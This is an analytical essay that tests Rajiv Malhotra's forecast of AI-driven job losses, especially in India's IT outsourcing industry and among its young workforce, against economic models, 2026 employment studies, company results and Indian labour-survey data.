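# Rajiv Malhotra on AI, automation and the threat to Indian jobs

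## Malhotra's case that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates

Rajiv Malhotra is an Indian-American author and the founder of the Infinity Foundation, a think tank that promotes research and ideas about Indian civilization. He studied computer science in the United States in the 1970s and then worked in information technology for some years, as Ajit Balakrishnan notes in *The threats of 'Western Universalism'*, a review for the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Malhotra later left technology for the humanities and social sciences. He explains in *Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence & Law and Rajiv Malhotra discuss*, on his website, that he returned to AI around 2016 because he thought India had fallen about ten years behind the United States and China.

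The result was *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power: 5 Battlegrounds*, a 520-page book that Rupa published in early 2021. The battlegrounds are, in order, jobs, world power, human agency, the self and India. Malhotra uses "artificial intelligence" to cover a range of technologies, including robotics, smart manufacturing and 5G networks, so his forecast concerns automation in general as well as the chatbots and coding tools that arrived after he wrote.

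Malhotra argues that AI will take over more work, and sooner, than earlier machines did, and that it will create too few new jobs to make up the loss. He expects India to suffer more than most countries, because its IT services industry sells cheap labour to foreign clients and because its huge young population needs more jobs than the economy can create. Many of those who lose their work will never find more, he says, and if society simply pays for their upkeep they will end up dependent on the people who own the machines. What he calls digital colonization, a country's dependence on AI and digital platforms owned in the United States or China, underlies all of this. The other claims depend on the first, since India would face a much more ordinary problem of adjustment if AI created plenty of new work.

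### The Luddites, and why this time might differ

Malhotra starts from the strongest evidence against his own view. In passages that appear in *The 5 Battlegrounds*, on Rajiv Malhotra's website, he retells the story of the Luddites, the skilled British handloom weavers who smashed power looms in the nineteenth century. They did lose work and wages. But mechanization made the country richer, people reinvested the wealth, and later generations found jobs that had not existed before. Economists call the belief that machines cause lasting unemployment the "Luddite fallacy" (Malhotra attaches the phrase to the opposite, reassuring view). He sees the same pattern when Western farm workers moved to factories and when factory workers moved into services, and he breaks it into three stages:

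1. Machines reduced the number of workers of the old kind in a sector.
2. The surplus workers moved to other sectors and raised production there.
3. Goods became cheaper, which raised living standards overall.

He accepts all this as history. What he doubts is that the second stage will follow the first again.

His main reason is the speed of the change. Farming mechanized over several generations, so a middle-aged farm worker could carry on while his children took factory jobs, and schools had time to adapt. Malhotra expects AI to bring the same change within a single working life, which would leave many people in mid-career "too young to retire but too old to retrain easily".

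Malhotra bases his claim about the pace of job losses on *Labor 2030*, a report by the consultancy Bain & Company. By his account, Bain predicted abrupt change within a decade, with workers displaced two to three times faster than in the shift out of agriculture in the early 1900s or out of manufacturing in the late 1900s. He supports this with figures on how fast people take up new devices. The telephone took seventy-five years to reach fifty million users and the mobile phone took twelve, while smartphones went from one billion users to two billion in four years. These figures are weaker support than they seem, because they measure purchases, and a product can spread quickly without putting anyone out of work. The smartphone figure also measures a doubling late in the product's life, while the other two measure growth from zero.

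Earlier machines replaced physical and routine work, and people moved up into jobs that needed judgement, intuition and creativity. Malhotra's second reason is that AI is now entering those jobs too, in medicine, transport, the media and the arts. Some human jobs will remain, he writes, "but these will be fewer and fewer". His whole forecast depends on whether any level of human function lies beyond AI's reach, and he concedes that answers to that question are "speculative at best".

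He also argues that markets can't be trusted to fill the gap, and quotes Lawrence Summers, the former US treasury secretary, who warned against assuming that "the magic of the market" would make everything fine. He adds that new AI jobs will appear where the AI industry is, while the old jobs will disappear elsewhere. He cites the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, which expected automation to widen existing regional inequalities in advanced economies. Consumers around the world each gain a little from cheaper goods, but the losses are concentrated in particular towns.

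Malhotra predicts mass unemployment and labour shortages at the same time. He expects firms to compete for the few people with the latest technical skills, while most other workers face unemployment or a meagre living. He uses the term "unemployable class" for those at the bottom, whose skills AI has made obsolete and who cannot realistically retrain. He adds that longer lives will increase the cost of supporting them, and that the middle class "might virtually disappear".

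### Displacement and reinstatement

Labour economists ask the same question in a form that makes the disagreement easier to locate. In the model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed, an economy produces things by completing many tasks, and either a worker or a machine does each one. What employers spend on wages in total is then

wage bill = value of output × labour's share of output.

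Automation shifts tasks from people to machines, which lowers labour's share (displacement). It also makes production cheaper, so output grows and raises demand for workers in the tasks that machines still cannot do. New tasks also appear in which people have the advantage, and these push labour's share back up (reinstatement). Workers as a group lose only if displacement outweighs the other two effects combined, and even then the result may be lower pay instead of fewer jobs.

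DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the economics directorate of the French finance ministry, reduces AI's effect on employment to two opposing channels, the replacement of workers and the extra demand for labour that higher productivity can bring. The model does not establish which is larger. The paper concludes that research cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption of AI remains modest.

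Malhotra's three stages fit this model fairly well. The first is displacement, the second depends on both growing demand and new tasks, and the third is the productivity effect. His reasons for expecting a break from the historical pattern vary in strength. His claim about judgement and creativity matters because AI that can do cognitive tasks of every kind displaces more people and may also take over new tasks as fast as they appear. If it did take over the new tasks, reinstatement would fail and the historical pattern would no longer hold. Malhotra comes close to saying this but does not argue it through. He does not explain which new tasks might arise or why people would have no advantage in them.

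The speed of change and mid-career obsolescence also belong in the model, but they support a smaller conclusion. If displacement outpaces reinstatement, unemployment can be severe for years and a whole cohort can lose out. That is a reason to fear the transition, but it does not show that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates in the end. The Luddites, for example, were right about their own lifetimes but wrong about the long run.

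Malhotra's appeal to Summers adds the least to his case. Markets do not guarantee enough new jobs, but that was equally true in 1820 and gives no reason to expect a shortfall now. Malhotra asserts that there will be a shortfall when he needs to prove it.

Malhotra accepts that AI will make the world richer. He cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers forecast that it will raise world output by up to 14 percent, or almost sixteen trillion dollars, by 2030, and says that China intends to capture nearly half of the gain. He therefore accepts a large productivity effect but places most of it outside India. A country could then lose jobs overall even if the world gained them. This argument is better than his general one, and it doesn't depend on any claim about the limits of human ability.

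Acemoglu and Restrepo also argue that the worst technology for workers may be a mediocre one, good enough to replace them but not enough better than them to raise output much. Malhotra does not consider this possibility, and assumes throughout that workers will do worse as AI becomes more capable.

### What employment records had registered by late 2026

The most detailed test so far comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses anonymized records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The study follows a fixed set of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or change.

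Across all ages, they found no widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Both figures probably overstate employment growth in the wider economy somewhat, since a fixed set of firms leaves out those that closed.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment has fallen by about 11 percent since 2022 in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15 percent in data to July 2025. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people. There is little sign of extra dismissals, and base pay has barely responded. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do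 tasks outright, while employment has held steady or risen where they use it mostly to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks once they control for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026), writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank in Washington, rejected the AI explanation when the headline figure was still 16 percent. The revised data do not settle that dispute, but they make interest rates a less plausible explanation, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

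France shows a similar pattern in hiring. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026), published in October by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, examines hiring since late 2022. It covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Hiring of young people on permanent contracts fell more in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office occupations. But contract terminations also declined, and total employment at firms that reported heavy use of AI did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

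The second Journal du Net article also reports that jobs that are easier to do remotely are easier to automate. This is directly relevant to India, whose IT services exports consist of remote work. But the American researchers still found their gap after controlling for remote work.

Canada offers the strongest reason for caution. Young Canadians also have more trouble finding jobs, but CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reported in November that a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI is responsible. An earlier Statistics Canada paper, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people in highly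 exposed occupations had more trouble finding work than others, although it dates the rise in their unemployment risk to 2019, well before ChatGPT.

None of this resembles the mass unemployment that Malhotra predicted, and the Bain forecast seems to be behind schedule. If jobs were being displaced two to three times faster than farm work declined, payrolls in the most exposed occupations should have shrunk by now, but they have grown. The forecast has not yet been proven wrong, because it extends to 2030 and covers robots and other machines that these studies do not measure.

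The age pattern is a more serious problem for Malhotra. He expected mid-career workers to lose their jobs and young people to get the new ones. So far, experienced Americans in exposed occupations have done about as well as their peers in less exposed ones, and the losses have been among the young. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace the codified knowledge that formal education supplies, while making the tacit knowledge of experienced workers more valuable. If they are right, having the "latest knowledge" protects workers less than Malhotra thought.

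His prediction that machines would move into skilled judgement has held up much better, and was largely right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which AI systems matched or outperformed industry professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks, and models have improved considerably since. But the net loss of jobs that Malhotra inferred from this prediction had not happened by mid-2026.

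### Reviews, and whether Malhotra has changed his mind

Reviewers in 2021 had none of this data, and they mostly took the jobs chapter on trust. In a review reproduced on Rajiv Malhotra's website, the Forbes columnist David Teich said the chapters on jobs and world domination were the best in the book. He agreed that AI "will replace far more jobs than it creates" but offered no figures, and he admitted to bias because he had been saying the same thing. He also faulted Malhotra for treating AI as if it were only deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks. Teich did not run the review in his Forbes column because the book focuses on India.

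Balakrishnan is more reserved. He says Malhotra's technical background makes the book "worth a careful read" and lists the destruction of Indian jobs as the first of its warnings, but he does not judge whether the warning is sound. He gives more attention to Malhotra's long campaign against Western frameworks for understanding India.

Malhotra seems to have said little about employment since making his forecast in early 2021. The published description of a later podcast interview, Bharatvaarta's *India Is Losing the AI War*, covers India's failure to build its own AI platforms, caste politics, education and a proposed Ministry of Civilization, but does not mention jobs. A follow-up volume of essays opens with conversations with Malhotra, but none of the chapter titles listed on his website refers to work or unemployment. There is no sign that he has withdrawn or updated the forecast, which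 he made almost two years before ChatGPT was released by extrapolating from systems far weaker than those now in use.

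## Why Malhotra thinks outsourcing cannot last, and what AI has done to it

India's IT services firms develop and maintain software and run back-office work, mostly for foreign companies. Free Press Journal's *Wipro AI Initiatives Boost Productivity Equivalent To 20,000 Employees, Says CTO* puts the industry's size at $315 billion. The industry has grown largely through labour arbitrage, hiring workers where pay is low and selling their work where pay is high.

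An invented example shows how outsourcing firms make money. An American bank needs 100 hours of programming, and its own programmers cost it $80 an hour in pay, benefits and office space. An Indian firm offers to do the work for $30 an hour. Of that, $12 goes to the programmer and $11 covers managers, sales staff, offices and the idle time of programmers between projects. The firm keeps $7, a margin of 23 percent, and the bank saves $5,000 on the job. *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports similar operating margins of 24 percent at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and 21 percent at Infosys. A firm that bills by the hour has to roughly double its staff to double its revenue, which is why the industry has created so many jobs.

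### The labourers from Bihar

In *Exporting manpower and importing technology*, an excerpt from page 278 of the book, Malhotra compares this business to a building site. A contractor recruits villagers from Bihar, one of India's poorest states, to work as labourers in Delhi. They send money home, perhaps buy a scooter, and become the heroes of their village. But they own "not so much as a single brick" of the building, and once it is finished they have to look for another job. The contractor has made a quick profit with little effort. The labourers stand for India's programmers, the contractor for the IT services firms, and the building's owner for the American client.

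Malhotra calls the model "rickety" and gives three reasons, starting with wages. Arbitrage works only while Indian pay stays well below American pay. If the bank in the example insists on halving its costs, the Indian firm can charge at most $40 an hour, and the programmer's wage cannot rise above $22 unless the firm accepts a smaller profit or trims its overheads. Malhotra argues that holding pay down drives the best people abroad. *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, published in October 2025 by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, lends this some support by reporting that more AI talent leaves India than arrives. But the wage ceiling can rise in rupees, because a weaker rupee lets a firm raise pay at home without charging clients more dollars. Business Standard's *Wipro Q2 results* (2026) reports that Wipro's total revenue in the September 2026 quarter was 9.1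 percent higher than a year earlier in rupees, while its IT services revenue was only 0.3 percent higher in dollars. Most of that difference probably reflects a weaker rupee.

His second reason is that other developing countries can enter outsourcing and underbid India. That is a real threat in simple work, but few countries could match India's scale. The NITI Aayog roadmap counts 7.5 to 8 million technology workers in India in 2023, including those outside the IT industry.

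Finally, client countries tighten their immigration laws to protect their own workers, which makes India's exports depend on foreign politics. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports that tougher American visa policies have forced the firms to hire more people locally, which has helped push up their subcontracting costs. Still, visa rules affect only the staff who travel to the client, not programmers who work from Bengaluru. Tighter rules also weaken Malhotra's point about wages, because people who cannot get an American visa are more likely to stay in India.

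Malhotra concedes that labour arbitrage brings quick employment and trains the workforce. He objects to middlemen getting rich at the workers' expense and to planners treating the model as permanent.

The three weaknesses Malhotra identifies do not include automation, and the industry has kept growing for decades despite all of them. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage on his website, he argues that AI is eroding the low-wage advantage of developing countries, but there he is writing about factory jobs. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2016) on automation and the American political backlash had already made the connection to software, warning that the Indian IT industry might struggle to sustain its arbitrage of skilled labour.

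### When the hours disappear

AI adds a fourth weakness, more serious than the other three. Suppose AI cuts the bank's job from 100 hours to 30, and ignore the cost of the AI itself. The bank's own staff can now do the work for $2,400, less than the $3,000 the Indian firm used to charge. If the Indian firm uses the same tools, its price falls to $900. That is still much cheaper, but sending the job abroad now saves the bank only $1,500, which has to justify the trouble of managing a distant supplier. The gap in hourly pay is as wide as before, but it applies to fewer hours, and if AI did the whole job, Indian wages would not matter.

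AI's effect on employment depends on how much work clients order. The hours an industry needs equal the amount of work multiplied by the hours each unit takes. If AI cuts the hours per unit by a share *s*, employment stays level only if the amount of work grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*).

| Cut in hours per unit of work | Extra work needed to keep every job | Years to get there if work grows 5 percent a year |
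|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 2 |
| 20% | 25% | 5 |
| 30% | 43% | 7 |
| 50% | 100% | 14 |
| 60% | 150% | 19 |

Optimists and pessimists can agree on *s* but disagree about jobs. If the firm passes the whole saving on to its clients, the price of a unit of work also falls by *s*, and employment holds only if clients spend at least as much as before, which means the price elasticity of demand must be at least one. Optimists believe that companies have long lists of software they could never afford and will now order. Pessimists think a bank needs only so much software, or that it will use AI to build the extra software itself. If the Indian firm instead keeps the saving as profit, its price does not fall and clients have no new reason to order more, so jobs are lost.

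The NITI Aayog roadmap puts the productivity gain in software development at 10 to 20 percent, based on the Boston Consulting Group's observations of more than 35 pilot accounts. The gain was 15 to 25 percent in writing code, testing and documentation, but at most 10 percent in working out what the client needs and in putting the software into use. For simple applications, such as a custom dashboard, it could reach 50 to 60 percent.

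Those figures are already old. Coding agents, AI programs that write software, run it and fix their own errors with little supervision, now often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. The saving on coding is therefore probably well above the roadmap's range, though coding is only part of what clients pay for.

### The firms' results to September 2026

Most of the jobs have survived so far. In 2025 TCS, the largest of the firms, decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people, about 3 percent of its staff, a decision Business Standard calls unprecedented. It has since added employees for three quarters in a row. The five largest firms together added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, when the TCS layoffs held the total down.

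Headcount trends differ among the firms. TCS had 598,056 employees at the end of September (Dhruvaraj, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, 2026), and HCLTech reached a record headcount (IANS, *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters*, 2026). Infosys also grew during the quarter but had only 551 more employees than a year before (EconoTimes, *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%*, 2026). Wipro lost nearly 3 percent of its workforce in three months, based on figures in a Telugu report (Andhrajyothy, *స్వల్పంగా తగ్గిన విప్రో లాభం*, 2026). EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) compares the firms' sales growth with currency movements removed.

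| Firm | Employees, 30 September 2026 | Change since June | Revenue growth since June |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 598,056 | +4,258 | 0.5% |
| Infosys | 332,542 | +4,480 | 1.2% |
| Wipro | 236,328 | −6,716 | flat |
| HCLTech | 230,339 | +6,450 | 2.3% |

This is slow growth for an industry that used to hire in large numbers. Gaurav Vasu, founder of the research firm UnearthInsight, told Business Standard that the top five were heading for their lowest net hiring in a decade. He also said headcount was still growing roughly in line with revenue.

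That could mean that AI has not yet saved many hours, or that it has and clients have taken the benefit as lower prices, so the same staff do more work for the same money. Some evidence supports the second reading. IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) summarizes a review of 15 firms in which the bank BNP Paribas found that clients were demanding the productivity gains for themselves, and that this was shrinking the firms' older business even as AI-related work grew.

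Wipro's figures allow a rough test of the arithmetic. Its chief technology officer, Sandhya Arun, said in September that AI had produced gains equal to the work of nearly 20,000 employees, whom the company had moved to other roles. Wipro had about 243,000 employees in June, so AI had saved about 8 percent of their labour, and the company needed about 9 percent more work to keep everyone busy. But its IT services revenue had barely grown in a year, and its workforce was shrinking. Arun's account may still be accurate, because nearly 14 percent of Wipro's staff resign each year, and the company can redeploy people while shrinking if it doesn't replace those who leave.

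The firms are still hiring graduates. HCLTech took on 6,136 in the September quarter, Infosys is aiming for 20,000 this financial year, and TCS expects 25,000. Wipro has slowed, hiring about 1,000 in six months compared with 7,500 in all of last year. The job losses seem to be among more experienced workers. Neeti Sharma, head of the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that layoffs exceed replacement hiring, particularly among people with five to twelve years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. Sharma added that these workers may lack the skills for the growing number of jobs in AI, cloud and cybersecurity.

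This is the reverse of the American payroll data, in which employment fell among young workers but not experienced ones, and it is much closer to what Malhotra predicted. But one recruiter's account is weak evidence, and graduates are the cheapest people to employ, so pressure on prices could produce the same pattern without AI.

### Weak clients and multinationals' own offices

AI is only one reason for the slow growth. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists economic uncertainty and geopolitical volatility alongside AI's pressure on prices. Dhruvaraj's *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%* (2026) reports that Infosys has lowered its forecast of revenue growth for the year from 1.5–3 percent to 1–2 percent. Wipro's bookings of large contracts fell by 59 percent in a single quarter. A firm's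 accounts don't show whether a client postponed a project out of caution or needed fewer hours because of AI. The next eighteen months should help to distinguish these causes, because the firms now expect demand to recover in the year to March 2028. If clients start spending again and hiring stays flat, AI will be the more likely cause.

Multinationals are also opening their own offices in India, known as global capability centres, where they employ engineers directly. The NITI Aayog roadmap names Walmart, Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan among the companies that have recently set up AI centres there. When a bank moves work from Infosys to its own office in Bengaluru, Infosys loses the revenue but the job stays in India. The bank still benefits from lower Indian wages but no longer pays the contractor. The headcounts of the big outsourcing firms therefore don't fully measure technology employment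 in India, and the middlemen Malhotra dislikes could decline without all the jobs being lost.

### Forecasts, and who is making them

The roadmap sets out two scenarios for 2031. In the first, India's technology workforce falls from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to 6 million, and customer service employment falls from 2–2.5 million to 1.8 million. In the second, the technology workforce grows to 10 million and customer service to 3.1 million. AI could contribute some of the growth in customer service, because software that translates speech or softens accents lets Indian staff take calls that companies used to keep in richer countries.

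The roadmap's technology scenarios depend mainly on two assumptions, that IT services revenue will grow by 3 to 9 percent a year and that the price clients pay per full-time worker will rise by 5 to 8 percent a year. Employment grows only if revenue grows faster than that price. With the slowest revenue growth and the fastest price growth, a workforce of 7.75 million would shrink to about 5.8 million in six years. With the fastest revenue growth and the slowest price growth, it would reach about 9.7 million. Both figures are close to the published totals. In the middle of both ranges, employment hardly changes. Vasu puts the industry's current revenue growth at 2 to 4 percent, near the bottom of the roadmap's range. Employment has held up anyway because revenue per worker has not risen at anything near the assumed rate.

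The roadmap says that the outcome depends on what India does now, and recommends a national programme of AI education and training. Training could help firms win new kinds of work, but it would do little about the other dangers the roadmap lists, such as AI-based competitors in client countries and geopolitical instability. Some advisers also had an interest in this recommendation, since the expert council included executives from Infosys, Tech Mahindra, LTIMindtree, IBM and the call-centre company Teleperformance, all of which would gain from a better-trained workforce at public expense. The industry's trade body, Nasscom, and the Boston Consulting Group were partners.

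Vinod Khosla, a Silicon Valley investor, went much further in February 2026 and predicted that the industry could almost disappear within five years. If that means losing nine jobs in ten, employment would have to fall by 37 percent every year. AI might conceivably remove nine-tenths of the hours, but nine-tenths of the jobs would go only if clients bought no more software from India when it cost a tenth as much. It is hard to believe that they would order no more software at all, but easier to imagine that they would get the extra from elsewhere. Khosla's firm was an early investor in OpenAI and stands to gain if companies expect AI to replace this kind of labour.

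Mohit Joshi, the chief executive of Tech Mahindra, and Francisco D'Souza, a co-founder of Cognizant, have replied on the industry's behalf. Its leaders usually argue that AI will enlarge the market. Srini Pallia, Wipro's chief executive, calls AI "a long-term growth driver", though he said this as Wipro reported flat quarterly revenue. TCS has been more candid, indicating that IT companies could hire fewer people as AI agents spread. That statement deserves more weight because a company gains little by discouraging potential recruits.

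New kinds of work are appearing, as the economists' idea of reinstatement would predict, but on a small scale. TCS plans to have nearly 8,900 "forward-deployed engineers", who work directly with clients to introduce AI, and Infosys is aiming for about 6,000. Each figure is less than 2 percent of the company's staff.

### Owning the bricks

Malhotra's remedy is for India to own intellectual property instead of supplying the labour that creates it for others. He complains that even in AI, the main opportunity anyone has identified for Indians is to work for foreign clients, and that successful Indian start-ups soon sell themselves to foreign companies. He cites Halli Labs and Sigmoid Labs, both of which Google bought.

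He is right about how far India has to go. According to the NITI Aayog roadmap, India's share of the world's AI patents fell from 8–10 percent in 2010 to under 5 percent in 2023, and the country produces fewer than 500 AI-related doctorates a year. Ownership would also deal with each of the weaknesses he lists, because a company that sells a product does not depend on low wages, cannot lose its business to a cheaper workforce, and needs few visas.

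But it would not replace the jobs. Intellectual property is valuable because its owner can sell it repeatedly without redoing the work, so a product company needs far fewer people for each dollar it earns. Wipro's annual IT services revenue is about $44,000 per employee. A software company with revenue of $500,000 per employee could match Wipro's total with less than a tenth as many staff. India would gain profits, taxes and some control over technology it now depends on, and a successful product might support other businesses. But most of the people who test software or answer support calls today would still need other work.

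The analogy has the same gap. If the labourers from Bihar owned part of the building, they would collect rent once it was finished but would still have no job. Malhotra's proposal does not clearly give workers even that income. If a patent belonged to Infosys instead of an American bank, Infosys's shareholders would be richer, but its programmers would own no more than before.

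## Whether India's young population becomes a burden

India's whole technology sector employs fewer than 2 percent of the country's workers. Malhotra's argument about population concerns the other 98 percent, and above all the young people who have yet to find a first job. He disputes the demographic dividend, the extra growth a country can gain while a large share of its people is of working age. A simple identity shows where that growth comes from:

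income per person = output per worker × share of working-age people with jobs × working-age share of the population.

When birth rates fall, each adult has fewer children to support, and the working-age share of the population rises. If that share goes from 60 to 66 percent, income per person grows by a tenth without anyone becoming more productive. But this demographic dividend depends on the extra adults finding work. It disappears if the share of working-age adults with jobs falls from 56 to 51 percent at the same time.

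It is also temporary. In Vaishnav and Abraham's *India's Youth Boom Meets a Jobs Bust* (2026), a podcast interview, Rosa Abraham, an economist at Azim Premji University in Bengaluru, puts the peak at 2030, measured by the number of working-age people per dependant. Under other definitions, it comes in 2035 or, at the latest, 2040.

### Hands and stomachs

Malhotra calls the demographic dividend a mixed blessing. Young people have hands to work with, he writes on his website, but "they also have stomachs to feed", and they are productive only if they have jobs. Until they do, the country has to subsidize food, housing, schooling and energy for hundreds of millions of people. Supporters of the dividend would agree that it depends on jobs, but Malhotra thinks the economy cannot create them fast enough. He concludes that India's population is "an albatross that will amplify the challenges of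 AI".

He goes further and says that an India with "only a fraction of its population" could advance by using modern technology. A smaller India would have fewer people to feed, but also fewer workers and taxpayers and a smaller market. China, whose AI strategy he admires and fears, has about as many people as India.

He also says "large-scale migrations from Bangladesh and Nepal" are adding to the burden, and describes the migrants as mostly extremely poor, uneducated and a liability to the economy. He does not say how many have come. India has more than 1.4 billion people, so even ten million migrants would be less than 1 percent of the population. Migrants who arrive as adults also add to the workforce without India having paid to raise them. They may still strain housing and services where they settle, and compete with the poorest Indians for casual work.

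A review reproduced on Malhotra's website attributes to him a prediction that the world may someday discuss "de-populating the earth by eliminating the masses". The reviewer calls this ghastly, and nothing in the review suggests that Malhotra favours it. The closest idea in the book passages on the site is the hypothetical smaller India.

India's population is already heading in the direction he would want. Women now have about two children on average, slightly too few to replace the population in the long run. Abraham says the number of children under 15 has been falling since 2020, and the number aged 15 to 29 since 2025. The older group still numbers 367 million, according to The Wire, and 263 million of them are not in education. The pressure to create first jobs should ease over the next two decades, while the cost of supporting the old rises. Abraham worries that today's young people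 will reach old age without pensions, and that a smaller generation will have to support them.

### Counting the jobs

Malhotra gives no figures for how many jobs India needs. *India's Jobs in Transition*, an Ashoka University paper by Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), provides enough official data to work it out. The paper uses the Periodic Labour Force Survey, the government's main employment survey, for people aged 15 to 59. The share with work rose from 47 percent in 2018–19 to 56.2 percent in 2025, which added about 104 million workers, or 15 million a year.

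Roughly 24 million Indians reach working age each year, but others leave that age group, and many people study or stay at home. The Ashoka data imply that the working-age population grew by about 50 million over the period, or 7 million a year. With 56 percent of working-age people in work, about 4 million extra jobs a year would have kept pace with that growth. India added almost four times as many, so Malhotra was wrong on a simple count.

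The kind of work people found is much less encouraging.

| Type of work | Workers added, 2018–19 to 2025 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, nearly all self-employed | 42 million | 6.0 million |
| Self-employment outside farming | 24 million | 3.4 million |
| Wage work outside farming | 38 million | 5.4 million |
| Total | 104 million | 14.9 million |

Countries usually get richer as people leave farming, but in India people have been returning to it. Part of the increase in farm work comes from women working for themselves or helping on family plots for little or no pay. People who farm for themselves earn an average of ₹327 a day, while the median professional in wage work earns ₹929. Even among the wage jobs, nearly 15 million are for labourers in mining and construction.

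If only wage work outside farming counts as a good job, India has been falling short by more than 9 million good jobs a year, even without counting any effect of AI. The government changed its sampling methods in 2025, so the exact totals are uncertain, but a shortfall that large is unlikely to be a statistical accident. Malhotra's claim holds for good jobs, but not if work of any kind counts.

### Schools and the queue of graduates

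Malhotra puts much of the blame on education. He writes that enrolment is slightly above 50 percent in higher secondary schools and 25 percent at university. Half of grade five children cannot read a grade two text, and fewer than 30 percent of grade three children can do basic subtraction. About 66 percent of the workforce has only an eighth-grade education. He concludes that a large percentage of young Indians are unemployable.

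Access to education has improved a little since then. ThePrint's *State of Working India 2026* (2026), a press release for Azim Premji University's report on young workers, puts enrolment in higher education at 28 percent, which is normal for a country at India's income level. NITI Aayog's *Education and Skilling for Employment From Credentials to Learning Outcomes* (2026) reports better youth literacy and higher primary school completion. Learning remains the weak point, and the think tank expects India to struggle to match rich countries' results within 25 years.

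Colleges have grown faster than their teaching staff. The norm is 15 to 20 students per teacher, but private colleges average 28 and public ones 47. Dewan, Gupta and Kumar, in *Path to Progress*, report that only 54 percent of young people in higher education meet industry's standards of employability. Abraham cites similar tests but distrusts the concept of employability, because it is hard to measure and is easily used to blame students for a shortage of jobs.

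Her own report gives good reason for that suspicion. Nearly 40 percent of graduates under 25 who want work are unemployed, as are 20 percent of those aged 25 to 29. From 2004 to 2023 India gained about 5 million graduates a year, but the number with jobs rose by only 2.8 million a year, and the number in salaried jobs by 1.7 million. The Ashoka data show the same shortage, with India adding about 7.8 million jobs for professionals and technicians between 2018–19 and 2025, or 1.1 million a year.

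Poor schooling does not appear to be the main cause. If it were, the wage advantage of extra education should have grown, but over the same period it fell by 9 percentage points for finishing secondary school and by 4 points for a college education or diploma. NITI Aayog also found that richer Indian states do not have systematically better education indicators than poorer ones, although richer countries do. Better schools would help many individuals, but they would not by themselves create employers.

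The 40 percent figure leaves out people who are not looking for work. *Youth in labour market* (Surabhi, 2026) gives the broader count of 11 million unemployed among 63 million graduates in their twenties. Some of them are waiting for a better job, and more families can now afford the wait. It can pay off, since graduates start on about twice the earnings of non-graduates. But only about 7 percent of the new graduates whom Abraham's team tracked found salaried work within a year. Young men may also be losing the chance to study. The share of young men in education fell from 38 percent in 2017 to 34 percent in late 2024. In 2023, 72 percent of those who had left said they needed to support their households, up from 58 percent in 2017.

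### Who would get the new jobs

Malhotra expects the jobs AI does create to go to the few Indians with an excellent education, whom multinationals quickly hire, and the job losses to fall on the poorly educated. He thinks the new jobs within India will cluster in places like Bengaluru.

Malhotra is probably right about who gets the AI jobs, because few people with eight years of schooling qualify for them. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*, which draws on a database of 28 million job listings, shows that AI-related posts grew from 2.9 to 6.5 percent of South Asian listings between January 2023 and March 2025. A companion release, *Trade openness, technology adoption key to growth and jobs* (2025), reports that jobs requiring AI skills pay nearly 30 percent more than other professional roles.

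His point about location is weaker within India. Ahmed and colleagues find that the states most exposed to AI include Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru, Maharashtra and Telangana, while Bihar and Uttar Pradesh are among the least exposed. The same cities are therefore likely to gain AI jobs and lose older office jobs. Bihar would see few of these gains or losses, so the regional divide Malhotra fears would widen, but without the mass layoffs he seems to expect in poor areas.

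He also doubts that anyone will pay to retrain millions of workers. Employers' promises are "simply not backed by credible commitments", he writes, and serve partly as public relations. Economic theory partly supports his doubt. A company that teaches a general skill may lose the worker to a rival, so it spends less on training than the economy needs, and it has even less reason to train people it has dismissed. Retraining would also be expensive, at $5 billion for 10 million people if each cost $500.

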